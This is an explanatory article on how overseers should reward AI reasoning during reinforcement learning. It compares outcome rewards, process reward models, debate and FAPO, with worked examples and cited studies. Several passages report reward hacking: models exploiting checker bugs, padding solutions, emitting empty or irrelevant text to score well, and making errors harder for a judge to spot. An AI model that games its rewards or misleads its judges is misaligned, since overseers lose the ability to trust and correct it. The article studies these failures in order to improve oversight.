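# Should overseers reward correct conclusions reached through flawed arguments?

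## What an overseer can reward, and why the choice matters

When an AI system is trained by reinforcement learning, a person or program judges each answer it produces, and the judgement becomes a numerical reward that makes similar answers more or less likely in future. The overseer, meaning the person, model or procedure that makes the judgement, has to settle what to judge, which is difficult when an answer is right but the argument for it is wrong. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how an unsound method can reach the right number by coincidence. Striking out the shared 2 in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. Apart from trivial cases, the method works for only four fractions below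 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator.

An overseer who looks only at the final number will reward the model for 16/64. One who reads the working might well refuse.

### How a verdict changes a model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic training loop. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

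One popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes the average over several answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, give the formula. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and two answers earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

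This calculation doesn't record why an answer received a 1. Lambert explains that methods of this kind typically give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. So if the two rewarded answers got to 1/4 by striking out digits, training makes both the striking-out and the 1/4 more likely. Other algorithms use a second learned model to estimate a separate value for each token, which spreads the credit less evenly, but the credit still comes from the final reward. The model tends to produce more of whatever the overseer rewards, which may not be what the overseer intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting errors in how the overseer assigns it, instead of doing the intended task.

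### Overseeing systems that outperform their judges

This would be a minor problem if overseers could check every line of every answer. It is harder when the AI system is better at the task than whoever grades it, and the field that studies this situation is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2026 paper also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence about these protocols comes mostly from theory and experiments.

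*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise when others are done well without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by an oddly jointed robot. For harder tasks still, the person can't tell whether an answer is right even when it is fully explained, because a flaw can be too subtle to spot unaided.

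Critique and debate are two attempts to help with that last group. In critique, a second model, the critic, looks for errors in the answer and reports them to the judge (the person or model who makes the decision). The judge can then check a specific objection instead of searching the whole answer, though the objection may be mistaken. In debate, two AI systems take turns arguing before a judge, and each earns reward for winning. Debate relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

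### What a flaw proves

Critics and debaters both point out flaws in arguments, so it matters what a flaw establishes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "All toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but not sound, because its premises are false.

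An argument can also fail in the opposite way, by being invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. The encyclopedia gives this example: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. The same form would prove that the Earth is a basketball, since basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

A sound argument has true premises and a form that preserves truth, so its conclusion must be true. A deductive argument for a false conclusion must therefore have a false premise or an invalid form. A flawed argument doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is not a valid step, but 16/64 does equal 1/4. Logicians call the mistake of inferring that a conclusion is false because someone argued for it badly the argument from fallacy, or sometimes the fallacy fallacy.

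Much of what AI systems write is not deductive. A careful argument from evidence can have true premises and still reach a false conclusion, so outside mathematics a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that there is a mistake to find. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from mathematics, where many of the experiments have been done, to other subjects.

### Four cases and three ways to pay

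An answer's conclusion is right or wrong, and the judge either finds a flaw in its argument or doesn't, which makes four cases. In an invented example of 100 answers, 60 reach the right conclusion. The judge finds a flaw in 18 of those 60 and in 36 of the 40 that reach the wrong one.

| | Flaw found | No flaw found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 36 | 4 | 40 |
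| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so an overseer using one rewards 60 answers. If the judge's objections are valid, 18 of these are flawed positives, which are correct answers with at least one real error in the reasoning. Rewarding the argument instead, a form of process reward, means rewarding the 46 answers in which the judge finds no flaw, 4 of which are wrong. Rewarding only correct answers in which the judge finds no flaw leaves 42.

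The 4 wrong answers are rewarded only because the judge missed their flaws. If the arguments are deductive, all 40 wrong answers contain a flaw, and a perfect reader would have found every one. For that reader, rewarding sound arguments would give the same result as requiring both a sound argument and a correct conclusion. The gap between the two rules therefore measures how much the judge misses. The judge may also have missed flaws in the 42, since finding no flaw doesn't prove that an argument is sound.

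A flaw in an argument can be evidence against its conclusion without refuting it. Before reading the argument, the judge in the example should think an answer 60% likely to be right. The judge finds flaws in 30% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so finding a flaw lowers that probability to 33% (18 out of 54), and finding none raises it to 91% (42 out of 46). In terms of odds, finding a flaw multiplies the initial 1.5 to 1 by a third (0.30/0.90), and finding none multiplies it by seven (0.70/0.10).

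How much a flaw should count against the conclusion therefore depends on the model as well as the judge. With the same judge and a model that gets 95 answers in 100 right, an answer in which the judge finds a flaw is still 86% likely to be right, so a judge who treated every flaw as a refutation would be wrong about most of the answers it rejected. With a weak model that gets only 20 in 100 right, an answer in which the judge finds no flaw is only 64% likely to be right.

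The same cases appear in real data, in different proportions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models solve 79 hard physics questions and labelled each of the 237 solutions twice, once for the final answer and once for the first false step. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer. An outcome reward would have rewarded 154 solutions, about one in six of them flawed. The labels came from a slow process that combined physicists' annotations, a debate between models and a final adjudication, so they are closer to the perfect reader's than to those of a judge that can grade thousands of answers an hour. When eight AI monitors read the same solutions without seeing the correct answers, they caught 62% of the flawed ones on average and wrongly objected to about a third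 of the error-free ones, a much worse result than that of the judge in the table.

### With an answer key and without one

An answer key is a trusted reference answer or test that the overseer can check a conclusion against. For a competition problem it might be a number, and for a program a set of tests. The overseer needs a key to reward correct conclusions. Rewarding only answers with both a correct conclusion and a good argument also requires a key, because the overseer has to pick out the 4 wrong answers that read well. The overseer can reward the argument alone without a key.

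Answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the published physics questions and judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16. Even with a correct key, a crude checker may fail to match "0.5" with "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi point out.

A reasonably good answer key shows whether the conclusion is right, so the argument becomes extra information. But the key doesn't help much in judging the argument. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors the certified answer, the monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions, as expected, since a mismatch with the key already proves that something went wrong. The researchers found no evidence that the key helped monitors catch flawed reasoning behind right answers. The share of these solutions flagged fell by 8 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3.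 There were only 24 such solutions, so the decline may not be real, but a large benefit looks unlikely. A mechanical rule that flags a solution exactly when its answer disagrees with the key would catch all 83 wrong answers, raise no false alarms on the clean solutions, and miss all 24 with flawed reasoning behind a right answer.

Without an answer key, the judge has to work out from the argument whether the conclusion is true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of theorem proving, where there may be no final number to compare and the overseer wants the derivation itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) mentions summaries of long documents and open-ended research. Its experiments use mathematics problems but withhold the correct answers from the reward to imitate such tasks. The paper notes that anyone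 who had the answers would use them.

The judge in their experiments, a smaller language model, assesses only whether the final answer is correct, not the reasoning. It can do this partly by trying the problem itself, since it solves about two thirds of the same problems on its own. So the argument isn't always its only evidence. But the more capable the trained model becomes relative to the judge, the more the judge must rely on what the model has written.

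Without an answer key, a judge told to reward correct conclusions has only its search for flaws to go on. In the 100-answer example, it would reward the same 46 answers as a judge told to reward sound arguments, because answers are 91% likely to be right when the judge finds no flaw and 33% likely when it finds one. The two instructions lead to different rewards with the stronger model, whose flawed answers are still 86% likely to be right. A judge told to rule on the conclusion should reward those answers, while a judge told to rule on the argument should not.

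Without an answer key, a model can also gain by misleading the judge. An overseer who checks conclusions against a key gives no reward for a persuasive but wrong answer. But when the judge's reading is the whole test, the 4 wrong answers the judge accepted get as much reward as the 42 good ones, and training will make answers like them more common. The model can then raise its reward by making its mistakes harder to see, as well as by making fewer of them.

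### Right answers now, better reasoning later

An overseer may want a verdict to decide which answer to accept today, or to shape how the model reasons on later questions, and these purposes can call for different rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, testing debate mainly as a way to label answers for reward and less as a way to help a person find the answer.

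Someone who needs correct answers today and has an answer key can accept the 18 flawed positives, because 1/4 is just as useful when it comes from a bad method. In training, though, those 18 answers are examples for the model to imitate, and a model that has learned to strike out matching digits will get 12/24 wrong.

An early experiment supports this, at least on easy material. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one model on final-answer correctness and another to imitate worked human solutions to grade-school problems. The two did about equally well on final answers, with error rates of 23.5% and 22.3%, so an overseer who looked only at final answers would have seen hardly any difference. Among the problems each model got right, however, the one trained on final answers made a reasoning error in 19.8%,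 compared with 11.4% for the one trained on human solutions. These two figures are rough, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% and from 4.8% to 18.0% respectively, depending on whether both raters or only one had to report an error.

It doesn't follow that training should never reward flawed positives. Withholding the reward treats a right answer with a slip in it the same as a wrong answer, and many slips are harmless. Of the 24 flawed positives that Yeadon and colleagues found, 8 had their error in an abandoned line of thought or corrected it before the end, 7 had it in a side remark, and 7 made a numerical or algebraic mistake that didn't affect the conclusion. Only 2 reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. A rule that rewards none of the 24 penalizes 22 solutions for errors that their conclusions didn't depend on, although it might still teach a model to be more careful.

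Gupta and Joshi observe that the designer chooses what counts as a correct response. A checker that accepts 16/64 = 1/4, reached by striking out the 6s, is wrong to accept it if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer only wants correct fractions.

In debate, the two purposes are almost entirely separate. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training, after which the system can state its answer without a debate. The verdict in any single debate therefore matters mostly for its effect on training, and they accept that a debater who switches to a new argument halfway through should lose, even if the new argument points to a better answer.

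## Rewarding right answers when an answer key exists

According to Gupta and Joshi, developers now train most open reasoning models with outcome rewards checked against an answer key, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each question, often eight, and a checker grades them. In mathematics, the checker extracts the final answer, standardizes the notation and compares it with the key, while in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. Training then reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, along with whatever reasoning led to them.

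### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are right with sound reasoning, two are right with flawed reasoning, and four are wrong. The overseer gives 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning and 0 for a wrong answer, and has to choose a reward for right answers with flawed reasoning. The table shows the advantages under three choices of that reward.

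| Reward for a flawed right answer | Sound right answers | Flawed right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The first row is a plain outcome reward, which reinforces flawed right answers as strongly as sound ones. The last row is a strict rule that discourages flawed right answers as much as wrong ones. It also reinforces sound answers more, because their reward is now further above the group average. A reward of 0.5 still reinforces flawed right answers, but much less than sound ones.

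Even the plain outcome reward discourages flawed reasoning on average. If the four wrong answers also contain bad reasoning, then six of the eight attempts are flawed, and their average advantage is −0.33, compared with +1.00 for the sound ones. This is because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, which are marked wrong against the key. The problem is bad reasoning that reaches the right answer often enough to beat the group average.

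The choice matters most on a hard problem. Suppose the model never finds a sound solution, and its eight attempts consist of two flawed right answers and six wrong ones. A plain outcome reward gives the flawed answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The strict rule gives all eight a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A reward of 0.5 leads to +1.73 and −0.58 again, the same as a full reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving. (Some versions of the algorithm skip that division, and there the half reward would have half the effect.)

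Groups without a signal can be common. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, gives the chance that a group contains at least one right answer with sound reasoning as 1 − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance on each attempt and G is the number of attempts. If p is 1% and the model makes eight attempts, the chance is 7.7%, so a strict overseer would learn nothing from about 92 in 100 such groups. When a group fails, the study's system shows the model a report of its mistakes and lets it try again. It then trains the model on the successful retries as if the model had written them unaided. The retries produced usable right answers for 8.56% of the training questions.

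Rewarding a right answer reached through flawed reasoning isn't obviously better than giving no signal. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score the reasoning behind right answers, and found that the reasoning was worse on problems the model being trained had rarely solved at the start. On the problems the paper calls unlearnable, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training, although the model kept receiving reward for right answers.

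### What flawed right answers look like

Mang and colleagues examined the flawed positives of a small model trained on outcomes alone and sorted them by type of error. Sometimes the model inferred a general rule from a few cases, made an unproved assumption that happened to hold, or made an error that didn't affect the answer. In the strangest cases, which they call miracle steps, the derivation broke down but the right expression appeared anyway.

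*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example from a 2024 mathematics competition. Alice chooses a set A of positive integers. Bob lists every set of positive integers whose largest element is in A, and his list has 2024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of A. Each number a in A accounts for 2^(a−1) of Bob's sets, so the solver writes 2024 as a sum of different powers of two. This gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose elements sum to 55.

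The model miscounted the sets as 2^(a−1) − 1 and assumed that A consisted of the first few integers. It tried 1 to 10 and got a total of 1023, where it needed more than 2000, but still answered with the sum of 1 to 10, which is 55, the correct answer. In another example, a model derived the wrong cubic equation, found that k = 5 didn't satisfy it, and still gave 5 as its answer, which was correct.

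A model can misdescribe an image and still answer a question about it correctly. Lu and colleagues asked a model to count the horses in a photograph. It missed a pale pony on the left, invented a fourth horse partly hidden behind a fence, and correctly answered four. In a second case, the model had to say which of two pairs of magnets exerts the stronger force. It wrote that both pairs attract, although one pair repels, but correctly chose the pair with the larger magnet.

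Lu and colleagues describe the magnet answer as lucky, but that seems too harsh. The question was about the size of the force, and the model chose by the size of the magnet, so its error about attraction did not affect its answer. The horse count was right only because two errors cancelled out. A model that learned to invent horses would miscount the next photograph, whereas one that learned to choose the larger magnet would often be right. Lu and colleagues' judge scored both answers 0.

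### How common they are

Estimates of how often flawed reasoning leads to right answers depend on the model, the subject and the judge. In Ding and colleagues' study, a judge model found flaws in 20% to 40% of the right answers that three open models gave to mathematics problems before any further training. Lu and colleagues counted 20,600 right answers with flawed reasoning among about 230,000 answers in one training run, or 8.9% of all answers and roughly 15% of the right ones. They counted only cases in which two judge models agreed, and when people checked 1,000 of these, they found a real error in 95.8%. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar proportion in physics solutions.

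Rewarding a solution only for its final answer can reward wrong steps and penalize correct ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) split 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model into steps and had a judge assess each step. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have received the same positive reward as the correct steps. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have received the same penalty as the mistakes.

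Right answers are much more likely to rest on flawed reasoning when a question is multiple-choice than when it asks for a number or an expression. After ordinary outcome training, Ding and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model used flawed reasoning in 10.9% and 15.5% of its right answers on two sets of competition problems, but in 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A model that guesses among four options will get two of eight attempts right on average, and an outcome reward will reinforce both.

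*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models right choices after bad reasoning as a mixture of guessing and systematic preference. Adding options makes a lucky guess less likely. Plausible wrong options also help, because a model that reasons badly may choose one of them instead of the right answer. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) found that a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

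### FAPO: flawed answers as stepping stones

Ding and colleagues also tracked flawed positives while training a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward. The model's accuracy rose, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at about 30%. The number of flawed right answers therefore grew along with the number of sound ones.

They then repeated the training but treated flawed right answers as wrong. Scores on a competition test rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They concluded that rewarding flawed right answers helps a model early, when it can't yet produce sound solutions, and holds it back later. They also sorted problems by how often a model solved them and found the most flawed right answers among the problems it rarely solved. This second finding is weaker evidence about stages of learning, because the share of right answers that were flawed hardly changed when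 they followed a real model over time.

Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), gives these rewards:

- 1 for a right answer with no detected flaw
- 1 − λ for a right answer with a detected flaw
- −1 for a wrong answer

The penalty λ determines when training stops encouraging flawed answers and starts discouraging them. Let α be the share of attempts that are right and sound, and β the share that are wrong. A flawed answer has a negative advantage when its reward, 1 − λ, is below the group's average reward. Working this through gives the condition

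α / β > 2/λ − 1

The number of flawed answers does not affect when their advantage switches from positive to negative. Ding and colleagues chose λ = 1, so the switch happens when sound answers outnumber wrong ones. Sound, flawed and wrong answers then get rewards of 1, 0 and −1. These produce the same advantages as 1, 0.5 and 0, so the middle row of the table is FAPO's default rule. In that row, the model had two sound answers and four wrong ones, and the flawed answers got +0.30. If it improves to four sound, two flawed and two wrong, the flawed answers get −0.30. Because answers are compared within each group, the switch comes early on easy problems and late on hard ones.

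All this requires a judge that can find the flaws even when it can see the correct answer. Ding and colleagues found that many models were too critical. One 4-billion-parameter model caught 97.9% of the flawed positives in their test set, but only 69.4% of the answers it flagged were flawed. Such models often flagged trivial issues, such as unsimplified fractions.

They retrained that model on solutions in which Qwen3-32B, a larger model, had located the first error. They rewarded the judge for a correct verdict but deducted more the further the step it marked as wrong was from the actual error. This made it harder to earn full reward by guessing that a solution was flawed. The retrained judge caught 91.4% of the flawed positives, and 87.5% of its objections were correct, slightly better than the larger model that supplied its labels.

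About one objection in eight was still mistaken, but a partial reward limits the damage. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one of the two sound answers in the eight-attempt example. The strict rule gives that answer −0.38, which teaches the model to avoid a good solution, while FAPO's default gives it +0.54.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised the average score over six tests from 51.0 with a plain outcome reward to 54.8. Scores also rose in programming and general science, although all the training problems were mathematical. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on one set of competition problems and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the other, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on the multiple-choice test. When people checked 20 right answers from each model on each test, they found flawed reasoning in 15 of 60 with the outcome reward and 9 of 60 with FAPO, which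 is consistent with those results, though the sample is small. Training with FAPO took less than 20% longer.

A comparison of different penalties on the 7-billion-parameter model complicates the stepping-stone argument. The plain outcome reward scored 32.1, and the default penalty scored 36.8. Moving the switch to the point where sound answers were twice as common as wrong ones lowered the score to 34.6, while moving it to the point where they were half as common raised it to 39.6. By the formula, that last setting means λ = 4/3, so a flawed right answer earns −1/3. The harshest of these penalties worked best, so it is unclear how much tolerance early in training is worth. Still, none of these settings treats a flawed right answer as badly as a wrong one, so each keeps some signal on problems where the model has no sound solution.

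Lu and colleagues provide separate evidence that flawed positives do some harm. They trained a model to imitate sets of 50,000 right answers containing different proportions of flawed positives. When the proportion rose from none to 30%, scores fell from 63.05 to 61.29 on one test of visual mathematics and from 78.6 to 77.0 on another, but hardly changed on a test of reading high-resolution images. In reinforcement learning, the average score over eight tests fell from 66.7 to 64.7 when the judge had only the final answers, without the worked solutions.

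Lu and colleagues' judge caught 46% of flawed positives with no reference, 50% with the final answer and 82% with a full solution. The small benefit of the final answer alone fits what Yeadon and colleagues found in physics. But the comparison favours the full solution, because Lu and colleagues built the test set from answers that the same judge had already rejected when given a full solution.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

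A wrong program can pass weak tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses and analyses. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. One set of models was trained with rewards based on those tests. A second set was trained on the same exercises with rewards based on about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, and both sets received their final scores from the generated tests.

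The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to what the models could do. On exercises outside the training set, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper limit of the uncertainty range was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. In other cases, the generated tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow, or the program ran out of time. The audit was exploratory, and the share fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as Zhang refined the rules for what counted as wrong. The shares for two other model families were 45.37% and 62.78%.

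These programs pass weak tests but fail on other inputs, so they are wrong answers marked as right rather than flawed positives, and better tests would expose them. With Bob's list, the key and the model's answer of 55 are both correct, so no improvement to the key would reveal the flawed method. The overseer would have to read the working, or set the model similar problems and see whether the method fails.

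In training, an undeserving answer gets the same advantage as a deserving one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the generated ones, so all the reward went to suspect code. Yet the share of suspect programs among the rewarded ones didn't grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two of the model families. The untrained models were already making the same mistakes. Zhang concluded that the weak tests had selected existing errors and had not taught the models to exploit the tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were short, so larger models on longer tasks might behave differently.

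Gupta and Joshi argue from a wider set of studies that the damage depends on whether a model can find and repeatedly exploit a grading error. In one controlled experiment they describe, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker also rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Scattered bugs that happen to pass three tests don't give a model a general trick like this to repeat.

The same reasoning applies to flawed positives. The coincidence in Bob's list is hard to repeat on another problem, while guessing at multiple-choice questions works repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi also report a benchmark in which models had to find a logical rule but the checker tested only their labels for the examples. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

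### Is the outcome enough?

Outcome rewards are practical because comparing two numbers takes almost no computing and nobody has to grade the reasoning. They are also hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, the answer is correct at least 99% of the time. On one standard set of problems, such a checker accepted no wrong answers, whereas a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of them. Some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. However, rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, often because of formatting.

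Under an outcome reward, a model also gets full reward for reaching the right number by a new method, even one that no human grader would have recognised. A judge working from a reference solution could mistake a different method for a bad one, and the objections to unsimplified fractions show that even a small difference can be enough.

There is evidence that outcome rewards also improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning, as judged by a model. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes did better than the same model before that training, for every K up to 1,024. We would expect this from the eight-attempt example, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more reliably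 and so earns more reward on average.

Other results are less encouraging. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models on questions about images and measured how often their answers were both right and consistent with the reasoning given. Outcome training made right answers more common but left this rate unchanged, because right answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more common. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by having a second model try to predict the answer from the question and the written reasoning.

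The disagreement makes more sense if outcome training mostly selects among things the model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examined solutions to very hard mathematics problems by hand. On one set, the untrained and trained models each got 25 problems right. The untrained model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. The untrained model could already produce sound solutions when sampled many times, and training made them more frequent. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internals. Training changed which outputs the model tended to produce, but not how it represented arithmetic errors.

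If that is right, an outcome reward will favour sound reasoning on problems where sound reasoning is the most reliable way to the answer, as in competition mathematics with numerical answers. It will do so much less where a guess or a glance works nearly as well, as is often true of multiple-choice and image questions. An overseer with a good key has the strongest reason to check the reasoning on those questions. The results for FAPO suggest that the check is most useful for distinguishing right answers reached by sound reasoning from other right answers.

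*Prioritizing the Best* did this by comparing the right answers to the same question and rewarding the better-reasoned ones more. Its stricter score was 54.7% with that method, 52.3% when a judge scored each answer separately, and 47.4% with the outcome reward alone. In FAPO, the answer key still takes priority over the judge. A wrong answer earns −1 however convincing its argument, and a judge's mistake can only reduce a right answer's reward, not eliminate it.

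## Rewarding the reasoning step by step

FAPO's judge gives one verdict on a whole argument, but a process reward can be more detailed. The overseer splits a solution into steps, usually at the line breaks, scores each step, and combines the scores into a reward. People can score the steps, but a training run produces far more than they can read, so developers usually train a model to do it, called a process reward model.

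### One bad step

Suppose a shirt costs $40, and a shop takes off 25% and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. A model calculates the final price in four steps. It finds that 25% of 40 is 10, then subtracts 10 from 40 to get 30. It then takes 10% of 40 instead of 10% of 30, which gives a tax of 4, and adds this to 30 to get 34. The right answer is 33.

The scorer gives 0.1 to the tax step and 0.9 to each of the others, including the last, because 30 + 4 is 34. A sound solution would get 0.9 for each of its four steps. The model could also pad its flawed solution with twelve trivial steps, such as "40 is more than 30", which are so clearly correct that the scorer gives each one a 1.

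| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| One bad step | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| One bad step and 12 trivial ones | 14.8 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

When the step scores are summed, padding gives the flawed solution four times the score of the sound one. The average is harder to inflate, because every extra step also counts in the denominator. Twelve trivial steps are still enough to lift the flawed solution above the sound one, because the scorer rates trivial steps higher than real work. Padding does not raise the minimum or the product.

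Those two rules also have problems. The product penalizes length, so a sound solution of 25 steps scored at 0.9 each gets 0.07, the same as a four-step solution containing an error. Under the minimum, a single sound step wrongly scored low gives the whole solution a low score. If this happens at random to 5% of sound steps, it will affect 64% of sound 20-step solutions. Both rules also give high scores to a solution that avoids any claim the scorer might mark down.

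### From human labels to trained scorers

Uesato and colleagues measured reasoning errors separately from wrong answers because wrong answers are easy to filter out, but correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are not. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", but still gave the right total of 12 for two days.

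Raters labeled the steps by comparing each solution with a reference and marking the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues trained a scorer on these labels and used it to pick among 96 attempts at each problem. Of the right answers picked this way, 3.5% had a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% when they picked by majority vote.

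A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its step ratings agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, so the scorer learned to check steps without being trained to. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, since in mathematics bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

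Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this on a much larger scale at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current scorer, because the scorer had to be wrong about at least one step in each. They scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. The final scorer picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 attempts at each. On recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% when choosing from 100 attempts, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers.

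Lightman and colleagues also found some indirect evidence that marking solutions with bad reasoning as correct does harm. In a smaller experiment, they used their large scorer in place of human labellers. Scorers trained on its ratings of whole solutions did better than scorers trained on an answer key. The researchers attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the key marks as correct.

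All of this concerns choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what a model learns when it is rewarded for step scores.

Later work mostly looked for cheaper labels. One method, which *LeanPRM* (2026) traces to a system called Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step several times and checks how often it reaches the right answer. This saves human labour but relies on the answer key again, and a wrong step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads ordinary language. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes scorers that write out a rationale before grading, and applies the idea to answering questions from retrieved documents, where a step can be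 logical but unsupported by the source.

The scorer is still a learned model, no matter how the labels are made. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that this brings back the opportunities for gaming that answer checks had removed.

### What models learn to write

A model can raise its step scores without reasoning any better. It can write steps that look correct, add easy ones that can hardly be wrong, or adopt phrasing that scores well. The usual tests measure whether a scorer can locate errors or rank good solutions above bad ones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these tests don't show how a scorer behaves when a model is optimizing against it.

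*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum and the minimum in training. The researchers built a scorer from the labels that Lightman and colleagues released, and it was slightly better than earlier scorers at finding the first error in a solution. They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards that follow. Under that rule, the run collapsed by training step 25, and the model's test scores later fell well below where they had started. The scorer gave high marks to steps that planned a solution and low marks to mistakes in carrying it out, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problems.

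With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the model did about as well as one trained with an answer key in only about 30% as many steps. Then, around step 270, its process reward rose while its accuracy dropped sharply. The model had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This type of scorer reads from left to right, so its ratings of these harmless openings could not reflect that nothing followed them.

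Cheng and colleagues prevented this by adding an answer key for a tenth of the problems. The resulting model averaged 53.3% over five tests, compared with 48.3% for a model trained with the answer key alone, but nine tenths of the gain came from a single test.
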